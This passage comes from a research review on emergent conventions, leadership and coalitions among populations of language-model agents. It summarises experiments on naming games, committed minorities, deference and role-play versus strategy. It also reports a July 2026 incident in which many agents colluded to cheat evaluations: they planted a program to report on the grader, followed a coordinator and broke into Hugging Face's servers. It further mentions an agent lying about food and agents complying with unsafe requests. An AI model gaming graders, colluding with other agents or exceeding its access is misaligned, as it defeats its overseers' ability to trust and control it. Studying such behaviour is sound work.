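Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. For the colour groups, the three figures became 6.7, 8.0 and 4.8 percent. But reasoning does not reliably prevent factions, because the agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' study often reasoned at great length and still split, even on science questions.

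### How 24 agents settle on a letter

Groups often share customs as well as labels, and the naming game tests whether agents can develop a shared custom without a leader or a vote. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a version with 24 agents. A program repeatedly picks two at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Agents remember their last five games but are not told in the prompt that they belong to a population.

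Suppose the letters are Q and M, and the agents run on Llama 3.1. In the first round, Ada plays Q and Ben plays M, so both lose 50 points. An agent in Ada's position switches to M 95 percent of the time, and one in Ben's position switches to Q more than 99 percent of the time. In the next round, Ada plays M against a new partner that has just succeeded with Q and plays Q again. Ben plays Q against a new partner that has just succeeded with M and plays M again, so both Ada and Ben fail a second time.

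Ada and Ben now have exactly opposite memories. Agents with Ada's memory choose M 55 percent of the time, but agents with Ben's memory choose Q only 15 percent of the time. These rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Across the most likely memories at this stage, agents choose M 56 percent of the time. M therefore produces more matches, and because agents repeat letters that have matched, its advantage grows.

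All 40 runs with this model ended with everyone using the letter M, although agents with no memory chose the two letters about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears only when agents interact. In runs with ten letters, all but the oldest of the four models they tested settled on a shared letter within about 15 rounds. A round is enough games for the whole population to take part.

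They report a collective bias for all four models, but the evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs and Q in 14. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

### Invention or memory

Barrie and Törnberg object that the agreement is partly built in, because the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last letter that matched. In their *Reply*, Flint Ashery and colleagues defend this as a standard part of the naming game. A better answer is that the rule seems hardly necessary, since agents tested with both letters available repeated a successful letter 99.4 percent of the time. Still, the prompt rewards agents for matching, so it isn't very surprising that they eventually agree. Their tendency to agree on one particular letter is more informative.

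The other objection is that the models' training data includes descriptions of such games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. The experimenters reply that the models they tested interpreted the game as having a single partner. If every agent kept repeating its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree.

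Agents probably repeat successful choices because they know about coordination games. That knowledge doesn't explain why groups settle on M rather than Q, which can't be predicted from any textbook, so this collective bias is the best evidence that interaction adds something to what the agents already know. But the bias doesn't show strategic judgement, because agents score the same whichever letter they agree on.

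### How large a committed minority must be

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The table shows how many of these agents it took to convert everyone else. The "strong" letter is the one that populations tended to choose on their own.

| Model | Agents in total | Needed to overturn the strong letter | Needed to overturn the weak letter |
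|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 percent, and theoretical models put it between 10 and 40 percent. For the agents, the threshold depends on the model and on which letter the population already uses. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents. Claude's threshold was the same for both letters, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that it preferred one of them.

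A simplified example shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose an agent switches once at least three of its last five partners have used the new letter. If 10 percent of partners are committed, it switches in fewer than one case in a hundred, compared with about one in ten if 25 percent are. Each agent that switches then exposes others to the new letter, so a moderate increase in the minority can have a very large effect.

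The percentages also depend on the set-up. For three of the models, a minority counted as large enough only if it succeeded within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded given more rounds. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three games, and the team ran each Llama 3 condition three times, compared with ten times for the other models.

The experiment shows how a majority responds to a committed minority, but not whether agents would form one. The committed agents acted together like a coalition, even though they lost 50 points whenever they met an unconverted partner, because they followed a fixed rule and could not give in. Ordinary agents changed letters 97 percent of the time after failing in their first game, so they would be unlikely to hold out like this by choice. The closest parallel in a free-running society is Project Sid's priests, whose designers told them to convert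 others.

### How group size changes the result

Running thousands of agents through millions of games would be very expensive. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) avoided this by first measuring how likely a model was to choose each of two words given every possible memory. A memory held at most five past games, so only 1,365 memories were possible. A program could then simulate very large populations by looking up the probabilities instead of calling the model again.

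Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. For example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Populations of different models could also settle on different words even when their individual agents had nearly the same initial preferences. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

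In small populations, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome. This luck averages out as the population grows, and above a certain size every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with an equation:

change in *x_k* = (sum over all *i* and *j* of *x_i* × *x_j* × *P_k*(*i*, *j*)) − *x_k*

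Here *x_k* is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P_k*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The sum counts agents that acquire memory *k*, and the subtraction removes those that had it before. The equation is deterministic, so populations that start the same way always follow the same path. Full agreement on either word is an equilibrium, but it may be unstable, meaning a small disturbance leads the population away from it.

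This complicates the common check of repeating a run to see whether the result recurs. If ten runs of a large society produce the same custom, the agents may have had a good reason to adopt it, or a small quirk of their shared model may have decided the outcome because there were so many agents. Repeating the runs with a different model would help distinguish these explanations.

Agreement can be harder in larger groups. Flint and colleagues cite work showing that when agents can see the opinions of the whole population, agreement breaks down above a certain size. Large Llama populations failed to settle on either "old" or "young" even when agents had only local information. In Del Giudice and colleagues' leader elections, labels reduced success by 4 percentage points with nine agents and by 15 points with 25 agents, even though the clusters matched the labels less closely in the larger groups.

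### What controlled experiments add and leave out

Shuffling the labels showed what caused the split, which records from a free-running society cannot show. For instance, the records from Emergence World's mixed town don't establish whether Flora and Mira became partners because both ran on Gemini. In controlled experiments, researchers can also run the same group without the suspected cause and find out what an agent would have done with a different past.

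The experiments achieve this by removing much of what makes groups last. In the naming game, the program pairs agents at random, so they can't withdraw into a group with its own convention. Two letters might both survive if agents could choose their partners, and Flint Ashery and colleagues name more realistic networks as a next step. In both naming-game studies, all the agents in a population also ran on the same model.

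None of these designs tests whether agents would form a coalition on their own and keep it going because it benefits them. The label games let agents choose whom to contact but offer factions no rewards of their own. Chen's agents can give up points for their group, but the experimenter assigns their starting groups.

An experiment between the two extremes would give agents in a survival world like TerraLingua random coloured badges that have no effect on food or energy. Researchers could compare gifts and thefts with and without visible badges, among agents that had the same opportunity to meet. They could then let agents gain more energy by cooperating across colours than within them. If agents still fed only their own colour and lost energy as a result, the badges would have an effect beyond helping them coordinate.

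## How leaders and status ranks arise

The committed agents in the naming game changed how whole populations behaved, even though no other agents looked up to them or took orders from them. Observers of larger societies have often called some agents leaders, but have meant quite different things by the word.

Suppose everyone in a town of agents reads Ada's posts. Most of them believe Ben when he reports where the food is, agents that Cleo sends to fetch wood usually go, and Dov is the mayor. All four might be called leaders, but each claim needs its own evidence:

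- **Ada is followed.** The record should show that she receives more links, replies or votes than she would if agents chose at random.
- **Ben is believed.** The record should show other agents' answers before and after they hear from him, and how they react when someone else makes the same claim.
- **Cleo is obeyed.** The record should contain the order, what the agent then did, and some sign of what it would have done otherwise. Obedience is most convincing when it costs the agent something.
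- **Dov holds an office.** The town's rules should give the mayor certain powers, and the log should show Dov using them. A mayor may have no followers and persuade nobody.

### How attention concentrates

The usual explanation for agents like Ada is **preferential attachment**, in which agents with many links attract more. If agent *i* has *k_i* links, the chance that a newcomer links to it is

chance = *k_i*^*μ* / (sum of *k_j*^*μ* over all agents *j*)

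If three agents have 1, 2 and 6 links and *μ* is 0, popularity makes no difference and each has a 33 percent chance of getting the next link. If *μ* is 1, the most popular agent has a 67 percent chance (6/9), and if *μ* is 2, it has an 88 percent chance (36/41). Many human social networks have a *μ* of about 1, with a few large hubs and many people who have few links. Above 1, a handful of agents end up with nearly all the links. The formula does not include merit, so an agent can get its early lead by luck.

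De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3.5 agents behave this way. Agents joined a network one at a time. Each newcomer read a randomly ordered list of existing agents, identified by three-character names, and chose which to link to. The researchers varied whether the list showed how many links each agent had, and whether agents kept their names or swapped them at every step.

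| | Link counts shown | Link counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their names | A few agents get nearly all the links | Large hubs, with no advantage for older agents |
| Agents swap names | Hubs like those in human networks, with an advantage for older agents | Close to a random network |

Without link counts, hubs formed because the model preferred certain strings of letters. An agent in such a society can therefore become prominent because of its name. When the names were swapped and the counts were visible, *μ* was close to 1. However, the list contained only names and counts, so popularity was almost the only sensible basis for a choice.

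Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, gave newcomers to their 200-agent networks more information, showing them whom each agent was connected to. All four models they tested favoured well-connected agents, GPT-3.5 least strongly. But when the models added links to real Facebook networks, they gave more weight to shared friends and similar traits than to popularity. Popularity may matter most when agents know little else about one another.

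Agents on Moltbook are often in that position, and the site shows them public vote counts and a feed of trending posts. Price and colleagues found that accounts that joined early received a disproportionate share of attention, and they suggest that these features create the same feedback loop as on human platforms, only faster. Li, Li and Zhou found that the most influential agents changed from day to day. Both findings can be true, because an old account can keep a high total after others have stopped replying to it.

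Agents can also judge what a potential contact has to offer. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had agents send one another persuasive messages while working on shared questions. The recipient decided how much text, conversation and effort to devote to the sender. Stronger models generally became more central, but a role assigned in the prompt could matter more than model strength. Agents told to explain were more central than agents told to verify, even when the explainers ran on a weaker model. In those cases, false claims spread further through the network.

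Some of this was built into the system, which gave agents of the more prominent type more opportunities to connect, so an early lead tended to grow. The measure of influence was also the ratio of communication an agent sent to communication it received, which favours explainers over verifiers.

### Who is believed

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested how titles affect deference between two agents. Each agent rated the sentiment of a film review, saw its partner's rating and could revise its own. Barkett counted a move towards the partner's rating as deference. When both agents ran on GPT-4.1 nano, the one called a "junior trainee" deferred in 59 percent of trials and the one called a "senior expert and team leader" in 24 percent.

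Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The older model deferred in about 78 percent of trials whichever title it had. The newer one deferred in 37 percent as the senior partner and about 75 percent as the junior. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh titles. But the older model may change its rating whenever it sees another one, which would make the 78 percent weak evidence that it responds to its partner's capability. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with equal titles would help test this.

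An authority's presence may also matter more than its strength. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) told agents on eight models about a norm and varied who supported it. Conformity was 80 to 88 percent at every level of support, with no clear difference between an order from top executives and a norm that "a few people mentioned" casually.

Capability has clearer effects in debates. According to *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026), groups of mixed models improve mainly because weaker models adopt a stronger one's answers. In one comparison, doubling the stronger model's advantage left the adoption rate at about 61 percent but raised the weaker model's improvement from 7.9 to 16.9 percentage points.

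However, strong models can be persuasive even when they are wrong. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) placed adversarial agents among the peers advising a group's representative. More capable adversaries generally did more damage, and sharing a model family with the representative could increase their influence.

### Speaking first and talking most

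An agent may also gain influence by speaking early. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong agent and two weak ones debate for four rounds, using ten combinations of models and about 800 exam questions. On questions where the two sides had given different answers when working alone, the group adopted the strong agent's answer 21 percentage points more often when the strong agent spoke before the weak ones than when it spoke after them.

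The difference probably reflects more than speaking order, because a strong agent that speaks last may face two opponents who already agree, while one that speaks first does not yet face a majority. Debates between one strong and one weak agent would remove this problem.

In markets, making an early offer can be an extreme advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that shopping agents on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some tests, while acceptance rates for second and third offers were often between 0 and 7 percent. But speaking first does not always help. When agents negotiated meeting times in *CalBench* (2026), the average excess cost was 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the rest, a difference easily explained by chance.

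*ML-SPEAK* (2024) notes that, among people, frequent speaking is one of the most consistent predictors of who becomes a leader. There is less evidence for agents. When Xu and colleagues made debating agents more or less extraverted, this mainly changed the length of their arguments and had no consistent effect on their influence. Making an agent less agreeable did increase its influence. But every agent had the same number of turns, so the experiment did not test whether speaking more often increases influence.

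Researchers also need to distinguish a leader from an agent that merely receives many messages. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), any agent whose incoming messages exceed the group average by more than half counts as an emergent leader, and groups with such leaders do not consistently perform better. Some of these agents could pass the threshold by chance. If agents receive four messages each on average and senders choose recipients at random, about 11 percent of agents will pass it, so a group of 50 will almost always have at least one agent that counts as a leader.

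### Orders and working budgets

Agents can defer to a higher-status agent even when they should refuse its request. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) assigned statuses to agents, had one agent make unsafe requests of another, and found that lower-status agents complied more often than higher-status ones.

Nobody assigned leaders or ranks on the July 2026 message board. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes an emergent hierarchy there, in which some agents directed others. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the main coordinator made 196 assignments across six areas of work.

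One project on the board began because an agent's idea persuaded others to experiment, but a coordinator kept it going. The agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report on the grader after the agent's own run had ended. Several agents quickly tried this without being ordered to. Interest then faded until the coordinator made the project a priority, appointed a series of agents to run it and told them to find volunteers. Wijk and colleagues traced the eventual success to one of these recruits, which had technical help from about half a dozen others.

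The coordinator's large budget helped by letting it run for days. The first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers also had a large budget, and it soon became an important coordinator of the attack. A long-running agent has more time to read messages, check results and assign further work. It is also a sensible choice to lead a long project because it will still be running the next day. In the second case, however, the effect of the budget cannot be separated from that of the agent's technical success. Giving agents budgets at random and counting how often others carry out each agent's assignments would isolate the budget's effect.

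Some agents can direct and others follow without forming a lasting system of ranks. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups that organised themselves had at most two levels of management, even with 64 agents. Agents also reinvented their roles for each task. The 64-agent groups produced about 5,000 different role names, more than half of which appeared only once.

### What an office adds

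In election experiments by Faulkner and colleagues, candidates could be prominent in discussion and still win few or no votes. The standard groups had eight agents. Four were candidates with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive, and the other four voted on the candidates' plans for a shared resource. Prosocial candidates, who valued the group's return, usually won at least three of the four votes, while competitive candidates often won none. Yet agents mentioned the competitive candidates or invited them to speak nearly as often as the prosocial ones (averages of 63 and 83, a difference that could be due to chance).

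Elections helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. With GPT-4o, groups under a permanent prosocial leader harvested 221 units in total, against 179 for groups with elections, 118 for groups without a leader and 101 for groups under a permanent competitive leader. The personas also affected how much the candidates took for themselves. In groups with one candidate of each type, altruists harvested about 5 units per cycle and competitive candidates 11, and the sustainable amount was about 6. Some of the differences between groups therefore came from the candidates' own harvests rather than from anyone following their plans.

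*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) found that groups survived less often when their appointed leaders were more prosocial in Port of Mars, a game in which players share the upkeep of a colony. Faulkner and colleagues relay a possible explanation, that selfish leaders are better at pressing others to contribute. But the pattern also appeared when the other players knew who the leader was and the leader did not, so it cannot depend entirely on leaders deliberately using their position.

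An office can also give its holder power that doesn't depend on others' obedience. The kings in Borah's experiments could exhaust the shared resource whether or not anyone followed their orders.

A formal right to remove others may have little effect if agents are reluctant to use it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery that in some versions could not support them all. They readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them. Removing a member is more drastic than replacing a leader, but the groups that Seyedin and colleagues studied also kept nearly every manager they elected.

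### Four leaders compared

| Leader | Kind of leadership | Source of the position | Did others obey at a cost? | Could others remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencers in Project Sid | Persuasion, mostly through the vote | Designers' personas | Citizens paid the tax, but in obedience to the law | No, though citizens could reject their proposals |
| Sovereign in *Artificial Leviathan* | Office | Permanent concessions | Subordinates lost land and food but could not refuse | No |
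| Hubs on Moltbook | Attention | Visibility, early arrival and possibly chance | No known orders | Others could ignore them, and the daily leaders changed |
| Coordinator on the July 2026 board | Orders | Inherited notes and a large budget | Some agents accepted work that risked their own runs | No formal procedure, but agents could ignore it |

Only the coordinator's followers both risked something and were free to refuse, and it is unclear how far even they were obeying the coordinator. Recruiters did much of the persuading, and many of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose. One agent that was asked to ruin its own run treated the request as coming from the group, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

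A replication could send agents the same burdensome assignment under the coordinator's name, a newcomer's name or no name at all. If agents accept it equally often in all three cases, they are responding to the task or the group, and the coordinator has little personal authority.

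## Role-play or strategy: what the cases show

The agent on the July message board that decided it should "obey collective" may have judged that obedience would help the group, or it may have written what a loyal follower in a novel would say. Both explanations have serious support, but they predict different behaviour when the story or the payoffs change.

### The case for role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* starts from the text that models learn to continue. The novels, screenplays, biographies and news reports in that text give a model a large stock of characters and plots. A conversation that resembles a love triangle can lead the model to play the rejected lover, and a threat to an AI can lead it to play an AI that fights for its survival.

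The same text is full of cults, revolutions and arguments about Hobbes, and the cases gave agents many cues for such stories. *Artificial Leviathan* put its agents in a Hobbesian world, and a Moltbook post offered seats for prophets. TerraLingua's prompt told agents they were free to choose their own goals, and some of them later wrote freedom manifestos.

A model may declare a commitment it hasn't made. In twenty questions, for example, a model that says it has thought of an object usually hasn't chosen one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player reruns the final reveal several times, it may name several different objects. An agent's promise to defend another agent, Ada, could be equally empty. Researchers could test this by saving the simulation just before an attack on Ada and rerunning the agent's decision fifty times, with and without the promise in its memory.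 If the agent defends Ada equally often either way, the promise had no effect.

This account describes models before they are fine-tuned into assistants, and it leaves open the effect of fine-tuning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *ANIMASK*. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six fine-tuned models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decisions, they removed the character's persona, leaving only its name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. A judge model rated how forcefully the character acted in each choice, on a five-step scale from giving way to using force, theft or deception.

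The persona changed the rating in fewer than one decision in five. In about three quarters of cases, the model's own choice was already within the range the persona allowed. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which everyone waited.

This result counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, that a dramatic opening produces a dramatic plot. The models had a cautious character of their own, which fits Smallville's agreeable residents and the Claude town's near-unanimous votes much better than it fits the Grok town. But an assistant is also a role, so the result mainly changes which role matters. It also doesn't separate the effects of the story from those of the payoffs, because the agents without personas faced the same situation in the same fictional world.

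### Doubts about the simulations

A second criticism concerns the studies more than the agents. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and most reported a single run. The Smallville researchers mainly checked how believable their agents' interview answers were. The Project Sid researchers observed their agents and argued that they behaved like people.

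Larooij and Törnberg point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that comparing a simulation with well-known social patterns has another weakness, because the model may simply reproduce published research. They also see some progress in the field, since roughly half of the studies objectively compared the simulation with something outside it.

Much of this criticism concerns whether agents resemble people, which matters less here because agents could form a working coalition that looks nothing like a human one. Relying on single runs is a problem either way, and it affects Project Sid's 500-agent world and each of the towns in Emergence World. Cost is part of the reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation of 100 agents costs $5 with a cheap model and $100 with a better one. At the higher price, a thousand runs would cost $100,000,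 although their article gives half a million.

La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many of these systems are hardly multi-agent. Developers train the models one at a time to answer users, then script their roles with prompts and often let a central program decide when each one acts. The team found only 22 works that modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, without waiting for one another. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, only a few defined a way to measure it.

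La Malfa and colleagues discuss the reply that biologists and economists also identify emergence by observation, for example in flocks of birds and market crashes. That is a good defence of looking for surprising behaviour, but it doesn't help explain it. The criticism also applies to some cases more than others. *Artificial Leviathan* gave each agent one action a day from a fixed menu. The July board, which looks most like a coalition, best answers these objections because its agents ran at the same time, had no central scheduler, and mostly used a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate.

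### The case for strategy

Agents in several societies weighed consequences and acted accordingly. An agent on the July board dropped an experiment that it judged too risky for its own task, and two agents in the Grok town traded votes and both kept their word. Some of Chen's agents paid to leave a persecuted group, and leaders in the *Delegation Dilemma* exploited followers more often when losing one would do them little harm.

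Broken commitments can also be strategic. The agents that elected managers broke most of the deals researchers could trace. Breaking a deal may be sensible when nobody can enforce it. One agent in TerraLingua lied about food to keep others away.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* provides more general evidence from tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three reasons to think that the models reasoned about the game and did not just recall published results:

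- They faced unfamiliar opponents, including other language models and programs that behave partly at random.
- Different models had recognisably different styles of play.
- Their written explanations adapted to the opponent's moves.

The argument from unfamiliar opponents is the strongest of these, because a model cannot have memorised the moves of an opponent that is partly random. We would also expect distinct styles if the models were playing different characters, and written explanations may be incomplete.

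### A role can include strategy

The two readings are largely compatible. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* acknowledges that a played role can have real consequences if the agent can send email or move money. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was real whether or not the agents were playing hackers.

In the paper's example of a dishonest car dealer, one buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. An agent that plays the dealer well has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage. Playing a strategic character convincingly therefore requires keeping track of what each person knows.

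Evidence that an agent is playing a role therefore doesn't rule out strategy. We can still tell the two apart by looking at how the agent behaves when its role and its payoffs favor different actions. For example, a dealer that follows a cliché will tell both buyers the same lie, whereas one that considers the consequences will adjust what it tells each buyer.

### The four tests, case by case

The table applies the four tests from the opening section. "No evidence" means that published work doesn't settle the matter, so it should not count as a failure.

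| Society | Beyond the set-up? | Loyal at a cost? | Survives disagreement or defection? | Responds to incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Partly. Agents spread the party news themselves, but one persona contained the plan. | No evidence. Attending cost almost nothing. | No evidence. Agents rarely disagreed. | No evidence. The researchers varied no rewards. |
| Project Sid | Partly. Villagers chose their jobs, but designers wrote the tax and planted the priests. | Weak yes. Citizens paid tax without police, but had no particular use for the goods. | No evidence. The count of converts could not fall. | No evidence. The tax experiment changed the law, not the rewards. |
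| Y Combinator's Minecraft colony | Mostly. Agents invented rationing, though a list apparently gave them their leader. | Partly. Hungry agents asked before eating. | No evidence. The accounts don't show what followed a refusal. | Partly. Rationing followed hunger, but some agents sat idle. |
| *Artificial Leviathan* | No. Eight permanent concessions guarantee one sovereign. | Not testable. Subordinates could not refuse. | Not testable. Subordinates could not leave. | Weak yes. Robbers avoided repeating failures, but the prompt encouraged this. |
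| *Delegation Dilemma* | Partly. Leaders chose whether to exploit, but the rules made their victims leave. | No evidence. Exploited followers could not choose to stay. | Partly. Groups lost members and re-formed. | Yes. Leaders exploited more where departures cost them less. |
| Chirper | Partly. Agents adapted to their contacts late in the year, but personas explain some clustering. | No evidence. Following was free. | No evidence. The data contain no unfollows. | No evidence. Groups had nothing to win. |
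| Simulated party network | Barely. The camps largely disappeared without the political statements in personas. | No evidence. Following was free. | No evidence. The design included no defectors. | No evidence. Groups had nothing to win. |
| Moltbook | Unclear. Replies clustered beyond chance, but timing and shared owners may explain it. | No evidence. Posts and votes cost agents little. | No evidence. Open disagreement was extremely rare. | Conflicting. Studies disagree on whether upvotes changed what agents wrote. |
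| TerraLingua | Partly. Nobody scripted the manifestos, but they echo the prompt. | Partly. Two agents shared energy for 39 steps, at an unclear net cost. | Partly. A community outlasted a saboteur, but its punishers also profited. | Mixed. One agent lied to secure food, while others starved beside food. |
| Emergence World | Partly. Flora and Mira chose to team up, but their roles invited drama. | No evidence. The accounts don't show whether allies paid for each other's energy. | No, for that pair. Their partnership broke down. | No evidence. All the towns had the same incentives. |
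| AI Village | Barely. Organisers set most goals, and no lasting subgroup formed. | No evidence. Membership required no known sacrifice. | No evidence. No lasting group faced a split. | No evidence. Nobody measured how groups changed with the goals. |
| July 2026 board | Mostly. OpenAI planned no board, but had trained the model to collaborate. | Partly. Volunteers risked their runs, but many thought they had already failed. | Partly. Work continued despite ignored holds, but a mass shutdown obscures the rest. | Partly. Agents moved to projects that might help their own tasks. |
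| Label games | Partly. Labels produced the camps, but nobody told agents to form them. | Unclear. Camps hurt everyone, so loyalty had no separate price. | No evidence. No condition tested betrayal. | No evidence. The rewards stayed the same. |
| Chen's group experiments | No. Chen assigned the groups. | Partly. Favouritism shrank when agents could keep points. | No, given an exit. Agents on two models paid to leave a persecuted group. | Mixed. Agents paid to escape harm but ignored a free move to a richer group. |

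The answers in the last column are clearest where designers supplied much of the group structure, as in the *Delegation Dilemma* and Chen's experiments. Clear answers are mostly missing for groups that formed more freely, because nobody changed their payoffs. More data of the same kind would not fill the gaps. On Moltbook, for example, Li and colleagues describe "interaction without influence" and suggest that an agent's model or initial prompt determines how its writing changes over time. Only the agents' owners could test that, because only they can change the prompts.

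### Telling the same game as a different story

The most direct way to separate the readings is to keep the payoffs and change the wording. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an older experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which models played four games, described either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. They read the cooperation rates off published charts, so the figures are approximate. There were 300 trials for each combination, and these are the results for GPT-4:

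| Game | What pays best for the individual | Cooperation, business | Cooperation, friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting | 0% | 98.7% |
| Snowdrift | The opposite of the other player's choice | 0% | 99.0% |
| Stag hunt | The same as the other player's choice | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Prisoner's delight | Cooperating | 100% | 100% |

In the business story, GPT-4 cooperated much more when the payoffs favored it. Among friends, it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. The model could respond to incentives, but the story determined whether it did. GPT-4 is now many generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the pattern shows why testing with a single story can mislead. A researcher would have concluded that GPT-4 was strategic from the business story alone, but not from the friends story alone.

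Two versions may also give different results just because of a single word. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses 40 alternative versions of each game with the same actions and payoffs. A result that holds across most of them is unlikely to depend on one phrase.

### Disguising a familiar game

Current models often recognise the experiment they are in, so researchers also disguise it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) has agents choose between blue and yellow for 100 rounds, without naming the game or mentioning prison to them. In one condition, it tells an agent with a memory that its opponent changes between rounds.

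The condition with changing opponents is useful because an agent risks less retaliation when it betrays a stranger it won't meet again. A strategic agent should therefore cooperate less in this condition, while an agent playing a kind person has no particular reason to. Disguising the game isn't enough to show whether an agent is role-playing or acting strategically, because a capable model may recognise the game from its payoffs and still be reasoning about it.

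### Changing the payoffs

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by a constant. Defecting is the best individual choice in a single round whether the payoffs are 10, 6, 2 and 0 or 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. This tests whether agents react to the size of the numbers, but an agent that only maximizes points has no reason to change its choice. A better test of strategy would change which action earns the most points.

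In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each chose between a green action and a less green one. In 41 scenarios, all four choosing green was an equilibrium, meaning no agent could gain by changing its choice alone. In the other 12, all four choosing the less green action was an equilibrium. The researchers also varied whether agents had personas and whether they saw the full table of payoffs.

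When agents had personas, almost no group reached the less green equilibrium in those 12 scenarios, even when the agents could see the exact payoffs. When agents had no personas and could see the payoffs, groups reached it in 90 percent of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, 65 percent with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and none with the Llama and Mistral models.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override incentives. This reasonably describes the runs with personas, but removing the personas did not make the agents reliable strategists. In the scenarios that favoured green choices, showing the payoff table to agents without personas reduced Qwen2.5-32B's success from 96.1 to 16.6 percent. Agents that followed the payoffs should have kept choosing green. The models may have misread the table, which listed results for four agents under 16 combinations of choices. The instructions also told agents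 without a persona to act strategically, which may have prompted them to play a ruthless negotiator once they saw the payoffs.

The researchers also wrote each story to match its payoffs, so the two were not independent. A story about a carbon tax, for example, always came with rewards for choosing green.

### Comparing reasons with actions

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives reason to be careful about using an agent's written reasoning to judge whether it is calculating or acting a part. The researchers recorded 250 repeated games against five kinds of opponent and used a tool that reads likely words from a model's internal layers as it reasons. They then sorted the most frequent words into seven themes.

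Five themes appeared regardless of the opponent's strategy, and two varied with it. Most of the internal words never appeared in the model's written reasoning for that round. For example, the model often seemed to consider early on that it might become a victim, then drop the idea. An internal word shows only that a concept was present, not that it caused the choice. Even so, agents that talk only about loyalty may also be registering who could exploit them, and a careful written calculation may leave out what decided the choice.

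*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also examined the model's internal state. When it retold repeated games as decisions by a company's chief executive, with the same payoffs, researchers could read the opponent's strategy from that state with no consistent drop in accuracy. If that holds more widely, changing a game's story may change how agents use information about others without removing the information.

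Agents' actions can also contradict their stated reasons. Some of Chen's agents paid to leave their group although none of them had said they wanted to. For most questions about coalitions, what agents pay for is better evidence than what they write.

### Replacing the model with simple rules

Simulating some group behaviour may not require a language model. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of starling flocks, which modellers in the 1980s could reproduce by having each simulated bird respond to its neighbours. Two of the 35 simulations they reviewed, both of social media, were systematically compared with conventional models of this kind.

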